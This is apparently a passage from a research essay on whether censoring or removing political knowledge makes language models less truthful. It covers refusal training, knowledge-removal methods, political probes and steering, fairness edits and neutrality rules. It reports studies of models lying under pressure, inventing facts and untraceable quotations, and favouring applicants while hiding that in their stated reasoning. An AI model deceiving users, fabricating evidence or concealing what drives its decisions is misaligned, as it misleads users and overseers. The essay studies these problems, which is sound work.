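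Their improved method added a short note to the model's reasoning that acknowledged the pressure and declined to give in to it. It also added examples of legitimate instructions. Deceptive answers fell to 1 percent, and the model kept 28 of the 30 secrets. So a developer can reduce a model's lying while preserving its discretion, though a few steps of training on deceptive answers undid most of the improvement. The secrets were things like surprises for a friend, and the test doesn't seem to have penalised white lies, so it doesn't show that the model would admit to withholding a political fact.

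An open refusal has its own problems. The stated reason has to be correct, and the Chinese national standard doesn't list any event that a model must refuse to discuss. A reply that Chinese law forbids the subject might be false, so "my developer trained me not to discuss this" would be safer. If the refusal spread to questions about Kosovo, as censored answers sometimes do, the model would be citing a restriction that doesn't exist. A company might also fear that an assessor would think a chatbot harms the nation's image by openly mentioning censorship.

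After removal, the same words mislead in another way, because they imply that the model has something to withhold. A ReVa-style "I don't know" is true but leaves out that the developer removed the information, and a user could easily take the gap for an ordinary limit of the model. This omission matters a good deal on the broader view of honesty, which covers deliberate omissions. The model can't work out for itself that someone removed a fact, so the developer would have to teach it to say so.

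### From biology to politics

Evidence on political subjects supports the finding about refusal training, but there is no such evidence for the findings about removal. Gu and colleagues used only the biology questions, and no one appears to have repeated their tests on a model whose knowledge of a political event had been removed.

Some of the percentages would almost certainly change for a political topic. Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B are small, old models, and a biology question often depends on a technical detail, whereas the army's use of force in June 1989 comes up in encyclopedias, memoirs and news reports in many languages. A method that brings a model close to chance on virology might leave it able to recognise the crackdown from other clues. It is also unclear what the model would invent. It fills the gap left by a drug with generic medical prose, but for a political event it might draw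 on state media or foreign reporting, so an accidental invention could look just like an official narrative.

Zephyr also had no approved answers to the biology questions, so it had no ready-made reply to fall back on when RMU removed the facts. A Chinese chatbot, by contrast, may already have learned an official narrative. If a developer then removed the facts that contradicted it, the model might go on repeating the narrative. It would then be deluded rather than dishonest, even though its reply hadn't changed.

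The tests would be difficult to apply to some contested concepts. They rely on a correct option to check whether knowledge remains, and they treat "I don't know" as the right reply once the knowledge is gone. This would work for the date of a massacre or the name of a dismissed official. But if asked whether systemic racism explains a gap in wages, a well-informed model might honestly say that people disagree and explain their reasons. If it said "I don't know", the program would count that as an admission of ignorance, even though the model might have lost only its willingness to describe the dispute.

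## Can a contested concept be separated from the facts around it?

A developer might hope to remove a disputed idea such as systemic racism from a model but keep the statistics and history that people cite when they argue about it. The argument that this can't work has three premises:

- A contested concept bundles facts with evaluations.
- Models represent the facts and the evaluations together.
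- No available method removes one without the other.

If all three are true, removing the evaluation also damages the facts. The argument's conclusion that suppression must make a model less truthful needs a further step, because a model that loses a fact and outputs nothing about it makes no false statement. The conclusion follows only if the model keeps answering and makes up replacements for the facts it has lost, as RMU-treated models did in biology, or if misleading people by omission also counts as untruthful. The argument also applies mainly to representation-level removal, since refusal training leaves most of the facts in the model.

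### Facts and evaluations in the same word

Someone who calls an event a "massacre" is saying that many people were killed and also condemning the killing. Philosophers call such words thick concepts, and some doubt that anyone can split them into a neutral description and a separate judgment. But a model can often avoid the problem by saying who holds which view. For example, it can report that critical race theorists think the law sustains racial inequality and that their critics disagree, and both sides can accept that as true.

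But attribution doesn't determine which facts to mention, and a selection of true facts can mislead. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in systems that answer questions from news articles. They matched each of 1,907 questions with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article. A language model answered the question from each article separately, and the researchers split the answers into about 71,400 single facts. They then used language models to assess the facts found on only one side, labeling a fact as slanted if including it could sway readers.

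About two thirds of the facts appeared on more than one side, and only 7 percent were slanted. This suggests that people who disagree politically share most of the facts. However, the researchers kept only questions that each of the three articles could answer, which probably increased the overlap. Five human annotators also agreed only moderately about which facts in a sample were slanted, so people partly disagree about where fact ends and evaluation begins.

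### Political perspective inside a model

The best reason to doubt that models completely mix facts with evaluations comes from *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025). Kim, Evans and Schein prompted three 7-billion-parameter models to write statements in the name of 552 American politicians. They then trained probes on the output of individual attention heads to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

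For Llama-2, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real scores of politicians left out of its training. With shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15. The researchers then applied the probes to 400 news outlets without retraining, and the combined predictions of 32 probes correlated at 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant. The probes had therefore learned something more general than the records of particular politicians.

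Kim and colleagues also made essays on subjects such as abortion and gun control more liberal or more conservative by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's internal activity. This suggests political perspective is partly independent of any particular fact. But the raters judged the essays' slant, so the experiment doesn't show whether the facts stayed accurate.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, then strengthened or deleted it while the model completed 150 political prompts. After the deletion, the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with neutral facts about his office, but it still called Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the remaining lean may be spread through the weights, that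 partisanship may involve several directions, or that later layers may rebuild what the deletion removed.

Strengthening the direction changed the evidence the model cited as well as its opinions. When Tam pushed the model to the left on a $15 minimum wage, it cited an Economic Policy Institute study showing benefits for 41 million workers. When pushed to the right, it cited a Cato Institute study that put the cost at $1,200 per family. It also produced quotations that Tam could not trace and attributed them to real politicians. This supports the second premise, because the direction seems to carry information about which evidence and speakers belong to each side. But Tam's table of examples omits the unaltered model's completions, so it is unclear how many of the inventions such a small model would have produced anyway.

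Other research suggests that the overlap is partial. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that ideological directions worked well for detecting political bias but less well for simulating how people vote. This suggests that a model has several partly separate representations of ideology. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that post-training changes refusal directions substantially but leaves most factual knowledge where it was. However, *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that many models confuse different kinds of value, such as moral and grammatical value. An edit aimed at one kind of judgment could therefore affect another.

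### Removing race and gender from a decision

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provide the main example of a method that can separate a contested concept from the facts around it. They asked models to decide which job applicants to interview, using applications that differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details about the employer, all the models favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. For Mistral Small, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points.

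The researchers then altered the models' hidden states along directions for race and gender. For a single direction v of length one, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·v − b)v,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along v. After the edit, h′·v = b for every applicant. As an invented example, suppose that applications from one group average 6 along the race direction and those from the other average 10. The edit moves them all to 8. Ordinary ablation would move them to 0, where the model may never have seen an application, which could be why ablation severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

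The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to less than 1. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in the smallest. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network, a sign the researchers had not used to find the direction.

A developer can therefore stop an attribute from influencing a decision without much loss of general ability. But Karvonen and Marks say they weren't trying to erase the concepts of race and gender, and MMLU scores give little evidence of whether an edited model could still explain the history of segregation. A company could also use the edit only for hiring and turn it off for questions about history, which a mandate covering every answer would not allow.

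Removing a stereotype from a language model can damage its knowledge of related facts. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) compared stereotypical gender prediction, such as expecting a nurse to be "she", with factual gender prediction, such as knowing that "woman" goes with "she", in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. In Llama, the part of the network responsible for predicting gender from stereotypes could fully reproduce the model's performance at predicting it from pronouns. Switching off the neurons most important for stereotypes also made the models much worse at factual gender prediction. Some bias tests hid this damage because they counted the changed predictions as an improvement.

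The overlap may arise partly because both tasks end with the model choosing a gendered word. The researchers also switched off whole neurons, a cruder change than moving the hidden states along one direction. Still, their results and those of Karvonen and Marks together suggest that whether a concept can be separated from the facts around it depends heavily on the method and on what the developer wants to keep.

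Training a model to treat groups identically can also make its answers less accurate. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) reports that existing methods for reducing bias could make models reverse correct answers about real differences between groups. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models that fail such questions may be answering an easier question about equal treatment instead of the hard one about the groups. If so, they may fail even though they know the facts.

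### Three cases

The three premises apply very differently to the death toll of June 1989, Taiwan's status and systemic racism. The table compares these topics by what a neutral answer could leave out without being false or misleading. An omission counts as misleading if the missing information would materially change the user's understanding, which is close to OpenAI's definition of a lie of omission.

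| Question | What the answer can omit | What it has to include |
|---|---|---|
| How many people died in Beijing in June 1989? | The word "massacre", a verdict on the leadership, a single best figure | That troops killed civilians, the range of estimates, why the number is uncertain |
| Is Taiwan a country? | A yes or no, predictions about unification | That Taiwan governs itself, that Beijing claims it, how few states recognise it |
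| Does systemic racism explain the racial wealth gap in the United States? | A verdict on the theory, proposed remedies | The size of the gap, past legal discrimination, the main competing explanations |

In June 1989 the Chinese government reported that more than 200 civilians and several dozen soldiers and police officers had died in the Tiananmen crackdown. A British diplomatic cable put the total at 10,000. The authorities have never allowed an independent investigation, so a model that gave either figure alone would mislead the user. But the facts are easy to separate from the evaluation here, because people who defend the crackdown and people who call it a crime can both accept that the army killed civilians and that the number is uncertain. Suppression can still do harm, because Chinese censorship restricts the facts themselves. If a model denies the killings, the denial is false whether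 or not its knowledge of them is entangled with its other knowledge.

Taiwan's status depends on what makes a place a state. One view requires a population, a territory, a government and the ability to deal with other states, and Taiwan has a strong case on all four. Another view requires recognition by other states, and only about a dozen recognise the government in Taipei. A model can explain both views without choosing between them. If someone asks about Taiwan's currency or cuisine, the model can leave the dispute out. A neutral answer may still break a rule against separatist content, because it omits the claim that Taiwan belongs to China.

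Changing the political position in a model's answers can also change the facts in them. When Cyberey and Evans pushed a DeepSeek model to argue for Taiwan's independence, its answer included false claims of international recognition.

Systemic racism is the hardest of the three concepts to separate from the facts around it, but people who reject the concept can still accept some of the evidence for it. For example, the median white family in the United States had about six times the wealth of the median Black family in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve, and from the 1930s a federal agency refused to insure mortgages in many Black neighbourhoods.

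The concept is hard to separate from the facts when someone asks what explains today's racial gaps. In an invented example, Black workers earn 20 percent less than white workers on average, but 12 percent less than white workers with the same education. A critic of the theory might say that discrimination explains at most the 12 percent. A supporter might reply that unequal schools are part of systemic racism, so comparing only workers with the same education hides some of its effect. Both figures are correct, but giving only one favours a side, so a neutral answer would give both and explain the difference. A model without the concept might give both numbers but be unable to explain why people disagree about which one matters.

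### Whether truthfulness has a political lean

A rule that requires both accuracy and neutrality would be hard to follow if accurate models naturally leaned to one side. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) examined this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using reward models, which score answers during post-training so that another model can learn from the scores. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, after removing the few political statements they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic.

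The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, and larger models usually leaned further left. The researchers checked whether the models had picked up on wording common to false and right-leaning statements, such as "not", but this seemed to explain the result for only one training set. The lean was especially strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

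These reward models are small and old, and Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause. Many of the political statements also express values, so a higher score doesn't make them more accurate. The experiment shows that training for truthfulness can have political side effects, but not that left-wing claims are correct more often.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, goes further, arguing that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, partly because the far right more often rejects scientific evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. A model that gave false claims equal weight would look more neutral but be less honest. This reasoning could explain some of the lean on climate, but it is a poor explanation for the lean on labour unions, where people disagree largely about values and trade-offs.

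Later evidence also makes it doubtful that accuracy alone causes the lean. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) examined what four models invented when they answered questions about news articles. A classifier labelled most of the invented content as left-leaning, whatever the article's slant. Accuracy can't explain a lean in content the models made up, although the classifier could be biased.

### The case for neutrality rules and the reply

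Supporters of neutrality rules argue that models already distort facts for ideological reasons, so a rule against this protects the truth. The US executive order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, when users asked for pictures. On this view, the developers caused the distortion by putting diversity ahead of accuracy, and the government has good reason not to buy such a product.

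Some evidence supports at least part of this view. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black and female applicants but never mentioned race or gender in their written reasoning. This is unequal treatment, though not a false statement about the world. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) reports that a GPT model tended to reject misinformation about the AfD, a German far-right party, even when it had little knowledge of the matter. Those rejections may have been correct, but they didn't depend on the model's knowledge.

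Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested whether models treat comparable subjects on the left and right the same way. For example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity at length when asked to attack it, but refused to make a similar attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique. The researchers scored how evenly models framed both sides and how much help they gave. They then trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts to be balanced and helpful.

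| Model | Even framing (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 |

This is good evidence that a developer can make a model more balanced without making it avoid political subjects. It also weakens the argument that suppression must damage the facts, because the training changed how the model presented political subjects and did not try to remove any concept. Lai and colleagues had less success with four general methods for reducing bias. These methods worked mainly by shortening answers, which removed useful facts as well as slanted ones.

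Hagendorff would reply that balance is the wrong goal, since perfect neutrality would require indifference to harm and falsehood. For example, the training that Phan and colleagues used gave the highest reward for balance to answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. If one example is accurate and the other false, the midpoint is partly false. Phan and colleagues say their method targets only contested framing and leaves consensus positions alone, but someone still has to decide which positions those are. Their scores measure framing and helpfulness, so they don't show whether the answers became more or less accurate.

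The disagreement is therefore partly about what a neutrality rule should test. Checking that factual claims are accurate and requiring attribution where people disagree about values need not make a model less truthful. But a rule that requires equal treatment of every pair of opposing claims could, because some of those claims are false.

### The concepts named in the US order

It is unclear whether anyone has removed one of the five concepts named in the US order, such as systemic racism or unconscious bias, and then measured a model's factual knowledge. The closest experiments each did only part of this test. Suslik and colleagues measured factual knowledge, but the concepts they erased were mostly uncontroversial. Yadav and colleagues erased politics as a whole and did not check what the models forgot. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender to change decisions, and checked only general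 knowledge.

A direct test would remove the concept of systemic racism from a model and then ask it how large the racial gaps in wages and wealth are, what past laws and agencies did, what the term means to people who use it, and why others reject it. A model that could answer only the first two kinds of question would have kept the facts but lost its understanding of the dispute. Standard knowledge tests would probably miss that loss, because most of their questions have one correct answer.
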